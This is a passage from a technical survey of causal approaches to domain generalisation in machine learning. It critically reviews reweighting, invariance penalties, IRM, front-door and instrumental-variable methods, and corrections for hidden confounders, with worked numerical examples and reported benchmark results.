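3. Estimate the score as the share of images in the same Z cluster that also belong to the same C cluster, and divide the image's training loss by it.
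4. Train on simulated images too, which keep the high frequencies and label of one image but mix in low frequencies from another. This is meant to make the scores more accurate.

Whether this weighting is right depends on how the colours were assigned. In the biased version of Colored MNIST, the labels are apparently not flipped, since ERM could not otherwise exceed 95%. If so, digit and label are equivalent, and weighting makes colour independent of both. In the original dataset, a quarter of the labels are flipped, and the colour is based on the label after flipping. In the first training domain, shape and colour indicate the same label in 70% of images. With exact scores, each of these images would get a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and each of the others 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

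| First training domain | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 90% | 75% |
| After matching on colour across labels (Li and colleagues) | 50% | 75% |
| After weighting by 1 / P(shape given colour) | 86% | 61% |

Exact weighting would make shape a much worse guide to the label and colour only a slightly worse one. This happens because colour is an effect of the label here, so adjusting for it makes the digit's effect on the label look too small.

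The two methods in the table assume opposite causal directions for the same dataset. Qin and colleagues assume that features cause the label, while Li and colleagues assume that the label causes the image. Both adjust for colour, but Qin and colleagues want the effect of shape on the label, so they balance shape with colour. Li and colleagues balance the label with colour because they want the direct effect of the label on the image.

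Qin and colleagues added their method to two existing ones that already sample balanced batches. Average accuracy over six datasets rose from 72.3% to 73.4% with the balanced version of ERM, and from 74.0% to 74.8% with the balanced version of CORAL. All twelve individual results improved, so the gain is probably real, but nine of the improvements are no larger than the new method's standard deviation over three runs. On Colored MNIST, for example, accuracy with the balanced version of ERM rose from 60.1% to 62.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

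Qin and colleagues also tested the components separately on five of the datasets. Weighting alone hardly changed the average, which went from 67.3% to 67.4% for ERM and from 69.3% to 69.4% for CORAL. Adding the simulated images raised it to 68.5% for ERM and 70.2% for CORAL. They attribute this gain to better scores, but giving an image the low frequencies of another also directly weakens the correlation between colour and label, which would help under either graph.

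Under the fork, adjusting for Z biases the estimated effect of C on Y, but the network may still become more accurate if it relies less on Z. The improvement is therefore compatible with the fork, although they treat it as further evidence against that graph.

### Independence, or independence given the label

Many other methods add a penalty to ordinary training instead of adjusting for anything. The penalty is meant to make the model satisfy an invariance condition, such as independence between its output and the attribute. The right condition also depends on the graph.

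Veitch and colleagues start from a requirement they call counterfactual invariance. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if somebody had set the attribute to z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

If sentiment should not matter, changing a review from "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the predicted number of helpful votes. Nobody observes both versions of a natural review, so Veitch and colleagues look for a condition that can be checked in ordinary data. Let C now be the part of the input that Z, here sentiment, does not influence. A counterfactually invariant predictor depends only on C, so it must satisfy every independence that C satisfies.

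If the label Y causes the features C, and a hidden cause U links Y to the attribute Z, the path between C and Z is C ← Y ← U → Z. This path has no collider, so C and Z are associated, but conditioning on Y blocks it. The predictor f(X) must therefore be independent of Z given Y.

If the features cause the label Y, the path is C → Y ← U → Z. Y is a collider on this path, so C and Z are independent, but holding Y fixed would make them dependent. The condition is therefore that f(X) is independent of Z without holding Y fixed. Fairness researchers, for whom Z might be sex or race, call this condition demographic parity, and they use the term equalised odds for independence with Y held fixed.

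Kaur and colleagues derive conditions in the same way for each origin of the correlation, mainly for features that cause the label. The blocking rule gives the other direction, and the results can be put side by side:

| Why Z goes with Y | Features cause the label | Label causes the features |
|---|---|---|
| The label changes the attribute | C independent of Z given Y | C independent of Z given Y |
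| Hidden common cause | C independent of Z | C independent of Z given Y |
| Selected sample | C independent of Z given Y | C independent of Z given Y |

For selection with features that cause the label, Veitch and colleagues also require that C and Z together contain everything in the input that is relevant to the label. Kaur and colleagues show that if the domains also differ in C, for example because one hospital sees more women than another, only conditions that also hold the domain fixed remain valid.

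They prove that no single condition of this kind is right for every type of correlation. Independence given the label is right in five of the six cases in the table, but it is not a safe default because the sixth case is common. When annotators look at an image before labelling it, the features are a cause of the label, and a hidden common cause is hard to rule out.

Colored MNIST shows how much the choice of independence condition can matter for predictors, including randomised ones, that use only shape and colour. If the output must be independent of colour given the label, only predictors that ignore colour qualify, and the best of them is right 75% of the time. If the output must be independent of colour within each training domain, predictors can't use shape alone, because shape is associated with colour through the label. Their output can depend only on whether shape and colour indicate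 the same label, and none is right more than 50% of the time.

The opposite mistake, imposing independence given the label, does less harm. Let C and U be fair coins, let Z equal U, and let Y be 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.4C + 0.4U. Predicting Y from C is right 70% of the time, whatever happens to Z. C is independent of Z, but not given Y, so a penalty that imposed independence given Y would rule out using C on its own. Apart from those with a constant output, the predictors that satisfy the condition all depend on C + 0.19Z, so the penalty would make the network use Z, the attribute it was meant to ignore. The most accurate of these predictors is right 70% of the time in training, but only 64% of the time if Z becomes the opposite of U.

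### Experiments with the wrong penalty

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on text with the language model BERT. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to carry information about a random attribute, then trained the model to predict the review score. They treat the score as a cause of the text, because reviewers write to explain it. When they swapped the altered words, the best model with the matching penalty, independence given the label, changed its prediction for 1.4% of reviews. The best model with the other penalty changed its prediction for 2.8%, and strengthening that penalty greatly reduced accuracy.

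A further experiment used unaltered reviews, with sentiment as the attribute, and tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. When the label was the product category, which causes the text, a penalty for making the output depend on sentiment, applied without conditioning on the label, made the model more sensitive to the swaps. When the label was the number of helpful votes, which depends on the text, the same penalty was the right one and gave the best accuracy under shifts in the correlation between sentiment and the label. Without any penalty, the model predicted votes worse than chance once that correlation had reversed strongly enough.

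A third experiment used pairs of sentences that agree, contradict each other or do neither. Annotators had written the second sentence to fit a given label, and often used words such as "not" when asked for a contradiction. The examples were grouped by label and by whether they contained such words. Enforcing independence given the label greatly improved accuracy in the worst group, while the mismatched penalty gave no improvement.

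Kaur and colleagues worked with small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, in a version where the category of the toy influences the lighting. They compared four conditions on accuracy in an unseen domain:

| Condition on the features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| Independent of lighting given the domain | 76.2% |
| Independent of lighting given the category | 79.7% |
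| Independent of lighting given the category and the domain | 85.4% |

The last condition is correct because each domain contains different toys. On Colored MNIST, where the digits in all domains come from the same distribution, also holding the domain fixed made little difference (70.4% vs. 69.7%). In another version of small NORB, the camera angle also changed between domains but was unrelated to the category. When Kaur and colleagues ran their algorithm on the assumption that the category influenced the angle and not the lighting, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%, close to ERM's 64.0%.

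In these experiments, a wrong condition did worse than the right one, but even the worst condition in the table did better than ERM, which imposes no condition. However, Kaur and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using validation data that resembled the test domain, and nobody has such data for a truly new domain. Increasing the strength of a wrong penalty eventually reduced accuracy to below 40%.

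### Conditions on the domain

All these penalties require someone to have recorded the attribute. If nobody has, a method can only compare domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features φ(X) on which one classifier w is the best possible in every training domain at once:

$$\min_{\phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(\cdot \circ \phi) \text{ for every } e$$

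The idea behind this is that Y should be independent of the domain E given the features. Other methods make the features independent of E, or independent of E given Y. The blocking rule again leads to different conditions for the two causal directions if the domain influences whichever variable comes first:

- If features cause the label, E → C → Y, then Y is independent of E given C.
- If the label causes the features, E → Y → C, then C is independent of E given Y.

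In the earlier hospital example, the shadow on the X-rays fits the second graph. It is independent of the hospital given the diagnosis, but the probability of a tumour given a shadow depends on how common tumours are in each hospital. IRM would therefore exclude the shadow as a feature. To use it, one would have to assume that tumours are equally common in all hospitals or correct for the difference.

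Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, study three graphs in which they assume IRM's condition holds. In two, the attribute is an effect of the label, and ERM may use it. In the third, the attribute is an effect of C alone. Their example of the third is a hospital that predicts readmissions, where illness severity influences both readmission and the length of the first stay. Length of stay adds no information once severity is known, so ERM can find a good predictor without any penalty. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) also connects invariant representations to the causal structure of the data.

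Even with a suitable graph, IRM may not find the right features. Salaudeen and Koyejo cite *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) for the result that IRM can need about as many training domains as there are dimensions in the unstable features. With fewer domains, some combination of unstable features may happen to have the same relation to the label in all of them. That paper also describes a predictor that almost satisfies IRM's penalty because it matches the invariant predictor on most of the training data, but behaves like ERM on the remaining inputs.

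The version of IRM that researchers use in practice has another problem. Its penalty tests only whether multiplying the model's output by a constant would reduce the error in some domain. Kamath and colleagues found that a predictor that uses colour can satisfy this weaker condition.

For example, suppose that in their two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with labels coded as +1 and −1, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. One predictor takes its sign from shape, and its output has size 0.96 when colour agrees with shape and 0.29 when it doesn't. Rescaling this output does not reduce the squared error in any domain, so the penalty is zero. The predictor also beats shape alone in training. But in a domain where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, its loss (half the squared error) is 0.38,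 compared with 0.18 for shape alone and 0.30 for ERM. Among predictors that treat both labels alike, ones like this exist only when shape agrees with the label at least 85% of the time. The problem would not have appeared in the original dataset, where shape agrees with the label 75% of the time.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a reciprocal condition, which keeps the average output for each label constant across domains. With the same optimisation method, the reported test risk on two variants of Colored MNIST was 0.64 and 0.29 for this condition, and 0.69 and 0.47 for IRM. A model that gives both labels a probability of 50% for every image has a risk of 0.69. In the original Colored MNIST, shape satisfies both conditions, so a difference of this kind would be due to how well training enforces them, not to the graph.

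Despite these problems, most methods for generalising across domains in data such as molecules still use IRM, according to *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025). Unlike IRM, the paper's method doesn't need domain labels, but it still assumes that the label is independent of the domain given the causal part of the input.

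### Reversing the arrows

The most direct way to test the effect of a wrong graph is to train the same model on the same data with the arrows reversed. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) did this in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, a study of synthetic medical images. Researchers add such images to a training set to weaken unwanted correlations, for instance by making a diseased version of a healthy person's X-ray. They then have to decide what else in the image should change along with the disease.

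Ibrahim and colleagues compared three ways of deciding which variables change when one variable is changed. The deterministic model changes only the chosen variable. The undirected model also changes every variable associated with it, regardless of the direction of influence. The causal model changes, along with the chosen variable, only the variables that come after it in an assumed graph.

Ibrahim and colleagues first tested the models on coloured images of digits, where they knew the true graph because they had generated the data from it. In one dataset, stroke thickness influences stroke intensity, which influences the digit's colour. They changed one variable at a time, generated the new image and measured the other variables in it. The score is the log-likelihood of the measured value under the true model, so higher is better.

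| Variable changed | Variable measured | Should it respond? | Deterministic | Undirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | Intensity | yes | −7.03 | −4.17 |
| Thickness | Colour | yes | −5.05 | −3.72 |
| Intensity | Colour | yes | −5.93 | −3.91 |
| Intensity | Thickness | no | −2.19 | −5.25 |
| Colour | Thickness | no | −2.65 | −5.27 |
| Colour | Intensity | no | −3.86 | −6.95 |

The deterministic model did worse on variables that should respond to a change, and the undirected model did worse on those that should not. With the correct graph, the causal model was the best or not significantly worse than the best in every case. With all arrows reversed, it matched the worse of the other two models in every case. It left intensity and colour unchanged when thickness changed, and it changed thickness and intensity when colour changed. Going by the scores in the table, reversing the arrows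 lowered the log-likelihood by about 1.3 to 3.1 units, making the measured values roughly 4 to 22 times less probable under the true model.

Ibrahim and colleagues call this an extreme case, since a researcher would rarely get every arrow wrong. They suggest that someone unsure of the graph may do better with a deterministic or undirected model. In this dataset, each of these alternatives did badly on half the measurements, while the causal model with the wrong graph did badly on all of them.

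Ibrahim and colleagues did not reverse the arrows in their chest X-ray experiments, so their study does not show how much a reversed graph would harm a medical classifier. But their undirected model gives some indication, because it treats every arrow as if it also ran backwards. They assumed that age influences pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. When they used the undirected model to generate images with or without effusion, patients also looked older with effusion and younger without it. This strengthened the correlation between age and effusion that was already in the data.

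They then trained classifiers on the enlarged datasets and tested them on X-rays from a different collection. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. Without synthetic images, the gap in AUC between the best and worst age groups was 0.087. Newly generated images from the causal model reduced the gap to 0.052, those from the deterministic model to 0.055, and those from the undirected model only to 0.070.

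## Confounders that were never measured

Knowing the right graph does not help much if the variable to adjust for is missing from the data. For example, a hospital's records may leave out patients' income, which influences both the rest of the record and the patients' health. An unrecorded common cause U of input and label biases estimates of effects and also makes predictions unreliable in new domains.

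### Why predictions change when the confounder does

A model that has never seen U averages over it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_u P(y \mid x, u)\, P(u \mid x)$$

Even if P(y | x, u) is the same in every domain, P(u | x) changes when a value of U becomes more common or when U influences the input differently.

The earlier coin example illustrates both changes. The coin is now the unrecorded U, A is the input X and B is the label Y, so P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.5U. In training, X agrees with U in 80% of cases. In one new domain, U is 1 in only 10% of cases. In another, U is 1 in half of cases, as in training, but X agrees with it in only 20%.

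| Probability that Y = 1 | Training | U = 1 is rarer | X depends on U in the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among cases with X = 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Among cases with X = 0 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| If somebody sets X to 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| If somebody sets X to 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The first two rows give the best possible predictions in each domain. The last two come from the adjustment formula, whose weights P(u) also change in the domain where U = 1 is rarer, so even a perfectly adjusted estimate from the training domain is wrong there.

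Adjustment can also make predictions worse. Suppose we keep using either the ordinary training probabilities (0.70 and 0.20) or the adjusted ones (0.55 and 0.35). If the dependence of X on U reverses, the average squared distance from the best predictions is 0.09 for the ordinary probabilities and 0.02 for the adjusted ones. But if U = 1 becomes rarer, the distance is 0.02 for the ordinary probabilities and 0.04 for the adjusted ones, because X is still good evidence about U and adjustment ignores it. Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, describe the same trade-off, with causal predictors doing best under large interventions on the observed inputs and ordinary regression doing better under shifts in the hidden confounder.

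### Adjusting for a stand-in

If nobody recorded U, one option is to adjust for a proxy. *Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the domain label. The task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the domains are types of product, such as books or kitchen appliances. Wang and colleagues treat the domain E as a common cause of the wording and the sentiment. They build the adjustment formula into training, whereas earlier work, including Landeiro and Culotta's on text classification, applied it only at prediction time.

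They split the representation of a review into a domain-specific part and a part C that is meant to be invariant. One classifier predicts the sentiment from C alone. Another predicts it from C and a domain label, and averages the result over all training domains. A penalty pushes the two towards the same loss, because an invariant C should satisfy

$$P(y \mid do(c)) = P(y \mid c)$$

Every C that is independent of the domain satisfies this condition, but so do features whose meaning varies between domains. Suppose the word "hot" is equally common in reviews of books, kitchen appliances and electronics. Of the reviews that contain it, 80% are positive for books and kitchen appliances, but 20% for electronics. The ordinary and adjusted probabilities of a positive review are both 60%, so the penalty is satisfied and a model can learn that "hot" is a good sign. That inference would usually be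 wrong in a new domain that resembles electronics.

The approach also assumes that the domain label captures all the confounding. Adjusting for that label would not remove confounding by a reviewer's temperament, which varies within each type of product. The paper also misstates the backdoor criterion. It excludes descendants of the outcome from the adjustment set, whereas Pearl's criterion excludes descendants of the cause, so the paper's version would allow adjusting for a mediator.

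With four types of Amazon product, each left out of training in turn, the full model averaged 90.8% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for an ordinary BERT model and 89.9% for the best competing method. With reviews from four different sources, such as airline passengers and film fans, it averaged 90.0%, compared with 88.2% for BERT. The invariance losses on their own reached 89.65% on the Amazon data, compared with BERT's 89.53%, a difference of about two reviews in 2,000. The larger gain appeared only when the model also used the domain-specific part. The data were also an undemanding test of confounding, because every domain had as many positive reviews as negative ones. A word therefore could not become associated with positive reviews simply by being common in a mostly positive domain.

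Causal balancing instead reweights the training data to remove the confounding between label and input. Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* that the method assumes the label causes the input and needs several training domains to identify what to correct for.

### The front-door criterion

Under certain conditions, a recorded mediator makes it possible to compute an effect without knowing anything about the confounder. M satisfies the front-door criterion relative to (A, B) if

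- every directed path from A to B goes through M
- no backdoor path from A to M is open
- A blocks every backdoor path from M to B

The standard graph is A → M → B with a hidden U that influences A and B but not M. The effect of A on M is then free of confounding. So is the effect of M on B once we adjust for A, which blocks M ← A ← U → B. Combining the two effects gives the front-door formula:

$$P(b \mid do(a)) = \sum_m P(m \mid a) \sum_{a'} P(b \mid m, a')\, P(a')$$

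For example, let U be a fair coin, let A agree with U in 80% of cases and M agree with A in 90%, and let P(B = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4M + 0.4U. Someone who has recorded only A, M and B would find these probabilities that B = 1:

| | A = 1 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 82% | 58% |
| M = 0 | 42% | 18% |

The inner sum averages each row over A, which gives 70% for M = 1 and 30% for M = 0. Setting A to 1 makes M = 1 in 90% of cases, so P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. For A = 0 the result is 0.34, so the true effect is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32, whereas the raw difference is 0.56.

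The formula needs the 58% and the 42%, which come from the one case in ten where M differs from A. If M always equalled A, only the 82% and the 18% would remain. The same coin and the same rule for B would produce these two numbers, with a true effect of 0.4, but they would also arise if A always equalled U, M had no effect, and P(B = 1) were 0.18 + 0.64U. The front-door formula therefore needs overlap between mediator and cause, just as backdoor adjustment needs overlap between adjustment set and cause.

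### When the mediator is part of the network

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, apply the front-door formula to images. (They are not the group behind DRM.) Their mediator is h(X), the output of an early layer of the network. Since the image determines h(X), the outer sum disappears:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{x'} P(y \mid h(x), x')\, P(x')$$

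This formula requires the probability of a label given the features of one image and the pixels of another, a combination that exists only if the two images have the same features. In an appendix, Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that overlap holds because the probability of an image together with its own features is positive. That probability is positive, but the sum also pairs those features with every other image. If no two images have the same features, the only term that the data can supply is P(y | x), the confounded probability that the formula was meant to replace.

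A more basic problem is what Y stands for. If Y is the true label, the network's features do not cause it, because changing a feature does not change the animal in the picture or the annotator's label. If Y is the network's prediction, the features do cause it, but U then affects Y only through the image, so there is no confounding to remove.

In practice, Li, Zhang and colleagues replace P(y | h(x), x′) with a quantity they can compute, which is the network's prediction for x after a trial gradient step on image x′. Averaging these predictions over all x′ is approximately the same as taking one step along the average gradient, which they estimate by grouping the images of each class into three clusters and sampling from every cluster. They then train the network to have a low loss after the trial step. Updating the weights on x′ is not the same as conditioning on x′, although the method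 is a reasonable way to train a network.

The method raised average accuracy on PACS, the benchmark with several visual styles, from 79.5% to 81.9%, and from 82.1% to 85.3% when both networks trained with stronger image augmentation. MAML, an older method that also minimises the loss after a trial step, scored 79.6% and 81.4% in the same two settings. On a set of digit benchmarks with simple augmentation, the two methods tied at 76.5%, compared with 73.7% for ERM. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that MAML works because it learns causal features. The results are equally consistent with trial steps helping for reasons unrelated to confounding, especially since PACS has mainly diversity shift.

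Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same criterion to object detection in *Bridge*. Their mediator is a convolution of features from a large pretrained vision model whose weights stay fixed. They approximate the front-door formula by adding two averages, one of the features over all images and one of the mediator given the current image. The first average would be the same for every image if it were computed exactly, so the next layer could absorb it into its constant term and the adjustment would change nothing. *Bridge* instead computes both averages from the current image by projecting its features onto a small number of learned directions. This filters the features but does not average over the population.

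For comparison, they rebuilt a version of an earlier front-door module and included it in their experiments. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. All three detectors use the pretrained model DINOv3.

| New domain | No front-door module | Earlier module | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different camera | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
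| Fog | 57.7 | 60.5 | 61.6 |
| Night, rain and fog | 48.6 | 48.2 | 50.8 |
| Drone images in poor visibility | 47.1 | 46.8 | 48.4 |
| Clip art, comics and watercolours | 72.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 |

Bridge improves on the plain detector in all five tests, while the earlier module lowers the score in three of them. When Hong and colleagues added the components of Bridge one at a time in the fog test, the projection alone accounted for 3.2 of the 3.9 points gained. Discarding redundant features explains most of that improvement without reference to confounders.

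Making the features random would at least fix the overlap problem. Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2024), in *Robust Domain Generalisation with Causal Invariant Bayesian Neural Networks*, sample the representation r from a distribution that depends on the image, so the same r can in principle come from different images. But the added noise has nothing to do with how the image got its label, so P(y | r, x′) = P(y | x′) for the true label. The front-door formula then reduces to

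$$\sum_r P(r \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x')\, P(x') = P(y)$$

The result for every image is the overall frequency of the label. This is the correct answer to the causal question, since the network's features have no effect on the true label, but it is useless for classification. Gendron and colleagues' network does not compute this sum exactly. It combines the features of an image with those of other sampled images, and Gendron and colleagues report that it outperforms networks with fixed weights. They also find that two terms of their formula may depend on the domain, so computing them for a new domain may require information about that domain.

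A real front-door mediator would have to be part of the process that produces the labels. A radiologist's written findings could qualify if the radiologist sees only the image and the hospital derives the label from the findings, even if a factor such as hospital policy influences both the images and the labels. Someone would have to record the findings, and they would sometimes have to differ for the same image.

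### Instruments

An instrument is a variable I that influences the cause A, is independent of the hidden confounder U, and affects the outcome B only through A. Any association between I and B must then come from the effect of A. In a linear model, the effect is

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(I, B)}{\mathrm{cov}(I, A)}$$

Suppose A = I + U and B = 0.5A + U, where the instrument I and the unmeasured confounder U are independent with variance 1. Regressing B on A gives a slope of 1, twice the true effect. Dividing the covariance of I and B (0.5) by the covariance of I and A (1) gives the correct value, 0.5. Regressing A on I, and then B on the predicted values of A, gives the same result. Data on I, A and B cannot in general confirm that I is independent of U or that I affects B only through A.

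The domain itself qualifies if domains differ in their inputs for reasons unrelated to U and affect the label only through those inputs. This excludes the case at the start of this section, where U is more common in some domains than in others.

Researchers have also proposed using the inputs of one domain as instruments for those of another. A model first predicts the inputs in domain 1 from the inputs in domain 2, then predicts the labels in domain 1 from those predicted inputs. The method relies on inputs from different domains sharing content, such as the shape of a cow, while having separate confounders. In a linear version, X₁ = C + U₁, X₂ = C + U₂ and Y₁ = 0.5X₁ + U₁, where C is the shared content, U₁ and U₂ are the confounders, and all three have variance 1. If U₁ and U₂ are independent, X₂ is a valid instrument and gives the true coefficient of 0.5. If they have a correlation of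 0.5, perhaps because the domains are hospitals and income influences records in both, the estimate is 0.83.

The calculation requires pairs of inputs with the same content, such as the same animal photographed in two countries. Most datasets do not have such pairs. Random pairs share no content, so both covariances are zero. Pairing inputs by label makes X₂ depend on U₁, because the partner is chosen using Y₁, which depends on U₁. If Y₂ follows the same rule as Y₁ and each partner has exactly the same label, the estimate is 1.25, which is further from the truth than the 1.0 from ordinary regression.

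### Training for shifts in the confounder

The other strategy is to treat U as unknown and try to limit the damage when its distribution changes. Bellot and van der Schaar observe that hidden confounding invalidates IRM's condition. Suppose X = U + N and Y = 0.5X + U, where N is independent noise and U has variance 1. If N has variance 1 in one domain and 2 in another, the best slopes for predicting Y from X are 1 and 0.83. No single slope is best in both domains, so IRM would reject X, even though its effect on Y is 0.5 in both.

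At the true slope of 0.5, the remaining error is U, and the average of X times this error stays at 1 in both domains. This average is proportional to the derivative of the squared error with respect to the slope. Bellot and van der Schaar require the derivative to be equal across domains, whereas IRM requires it to be zero in every domain. In the example, the average of XY rises from 2 to 2.5 and the average of X² from 2 to 3, so the slope must be (2.5 − 2) / (3 − 2) = 0.5. The domain works like an instrument because it changes N but not U.

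If the variance of U differs between the domains instead, the condition no longer gives the causal slope. For example, if N has variance 1 in both domains but U has variance 1 in one and 2 in the other, the slope with equal derivatives is 1.5. This is a worse causal estimate than ordinary regression gives, but its prediction error is exactly −N, so its average squared error is 1 whatever the variance of U. If that variance rises to 10 in a new domain, the average squared error is 10 for the causal slope of 0.5, 2.75 for a slope of 1, and still 1 for a slope of 1.5.

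The method therefore finds a predictor that is stable under the kind of change seen in training, whether or not it is causal. Bellot and van der Schaar call it derivative invariant risk minimisation (DIRM). The objective is the average error plus a penalty on differences between the derivatives:

$$\min \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_e R^e + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_e\!\left(\nabla_\beta R^e\right)$$

Here n is the number of training domains and β the weights of the final layer. With λ = 0 this is ERM, and a very large λ enforces equal derivatives.

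Their theorem concerns new domains that are weighted combinations of the training domains, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. Negative weights allow extrapolation. For example, if U = 1 in 50% of cases in one training domain and 30% in another, a domain where U = 1 in 10% of cases is twice the second minus the first. If the confounder has two values, two training domains with different frequencies of U can represent every possible shift in its frequency, as long as P(x, y | u) stays the same. A confounder with more values needs more domains, and the number of values is unknown when the confounder is unmeasured.

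The theorem bounds the worst error over these combinations by the average training error, a term for differences between the derivatives, and a term for differences in the average of Y² between domains. Both difference terms grow with the amount of extrapolation, and training cannot reduce the second. For large shifts, the bound is therefore informative only if the average of Y² hardly varies between domains. The actual error may still be stable when this average varies more, as in the example with the slope of 1.5.

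In a simulation with hidden confounding and true coefficients of 0 and 1, the derivative condition gave estimates of 0.01 and 0.95, ERM gave 0.91 and −1.02, and IRM gave 0.75 and −0.76. The equations as printed would make Y always zero in this setting, so the simulation must have used slightly different ones. In further simulations, the two training domains differed in the mean of the confounder, of an input's noise or of the label's noise. DIRM's error stayed stable as each shift grew to five times the size seen in training. The causal predictor's error stayed stable only under the shift in the input's noise.

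They also tested DIRM on medical data:

| Accuracy on new data | ERM | IRM | DIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia from chest X-rays | 52.7% | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Parkinson's disease from speech | 62.8% | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| Survival after heart failure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 77.6% |

In the X-ray experiment, 90% of the pneumonia images in one training domain and 80% in the other came from American data, and the rest from a hospital in Guangzhou. In the test data, only 10% were American. DIRM had the lowest accuracy of all methods in training (84.4%, against 91.6% for ERM) and the highest on the test data. The survival experiment is closer to the problem of a missing variable, because Bellot and van der Schaar removed the patients' age, which is related to both survival and blood pressure. DIRM gained about two percentage points over ERM in that experiment, with a standard deviation of about one point.

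### Estimating how the confounder has shifted

Prashant and colleagues try to recover U and then correct for its new distribution. They need either a proxy V, which is a noisy measurement of U, or several training domains in which U has different distributions. Their method has three stages:

1. Train one network to estimate P(u | x) by predicting the proxy from the input, with U as the only link between them.
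2. Train a separate predictor of the label for each value of U, and weight their outputs by P(u | x). The predictors share all layers except the last.
3. In the new domain, estimate how common each value of U is from unlabelled inputs, and change the weights to match.

The third stage uses the formula

$$P_{new}(u \mid x) \propto P_{train}(u \mid x)\, \frac{P_{new}(u)}{P_{train}(u)}$$

In the coin example, P(X = 1) is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the share of cases with U = 1. If X = 1 in 26% of the new inputs, that share must be 10%. The formula then lowers P(U = 1 | X = 1) from 0.80 to 0.31, and the prediction for X = 1 falls from 0.70 to the correct 0.45. But the method assumes that U still influences X in the same way. In the domain where that influence is reversed, X = 1 in half of the inputs, as in training. The method would therefore detect no shift and keep predicting 0.70 instead of the correct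 0.40.

Recovering U in the first stage requires further assumptions. U must take a limited number of values, and every value in the new domain must have occurred in training. The proxy must be independent of the input given U and informative enough to distinguish the values of U. Each value of U must also have some inputs for which that value is almost certain.

The last assumption is necessary because the proxy alone does not determine how often it equals 1 for each value of U. Suppose the proxy equals 1 in between 20% and 90% of cases, depending on the input. If some inputs certainly have U = 0 and others certainly have U = 1, then 20% and 90% are the rates for the two values of U, and an input with a rate of 55% is equally likely to have either value. Without such inputs, the true rates could be 0% and 90%, and the same input would have U = 1 with probability 61%. Prashant and colleagues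 add a penalty that selects the least extreme rates compatible with the data, which is correct only if inputs that determine U with certainty exist. They prove that such inputs become more likely as the number of informative features grows.

Backdoor adjustment has almost the opposite requirement, that every value of U occur with every input. The two requirements do not conflict here because the aim is prediction. If an input almost never occurs with U = 1, the method gives little weight to the label expected for that combination, unless U = 1 becomes far more common in the new domain.

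In simulated data, the frequencies of the confounder's three values changed from 15%, 35% and 50% to 70%, 20% and 10%. Accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 48.4% for ERM and 52.3% for the best of six other methods. The simulation was close to an ideal case because the relation between input and label differed greatly between the values of U. The results on American census data are more mixed. In the first three rows below, a group made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data. In the last two, the mix of states changed.

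| Task | Hidden confounder | Source of information about it | ERM | Best of six others | Prashant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | disability | insurance and living situation | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance | age | artificial proxy | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Long commute | state | artificial proxy | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | state | three training domains | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
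| Same address as last year | state | three training domains | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

The largest gain was for commuting, where the proxy was artificial. With the only natural proxy, public insurance, the advantage over the best other method was 0.7 points, about the size of the variation between runs. That proxy probably also violates the independence assumption, because having public insurance depends on education and occupation as well as disability. The artificial proxies probably satisfy this assumption better than any proxy a researcher would find in existing records.

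Some of the competing methods had access to the true confounder in training, which makes the gains more impressive. However, none of them estimates the new frequency of U and reweights its predictions to match. The proposed method does, but only when it has a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new domain. It does not need these inputs during training, but without them the first patient at a new hospital would get a prediction based on the old frequency of U.

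### Sensitivity analysis

All these methods replace the assumption of no hidden confounding with another assumption that cannot be fully checked against data. Sensitivity analysis leaves the confounder unknown and calculates how strong it would have to be to overturn a result.

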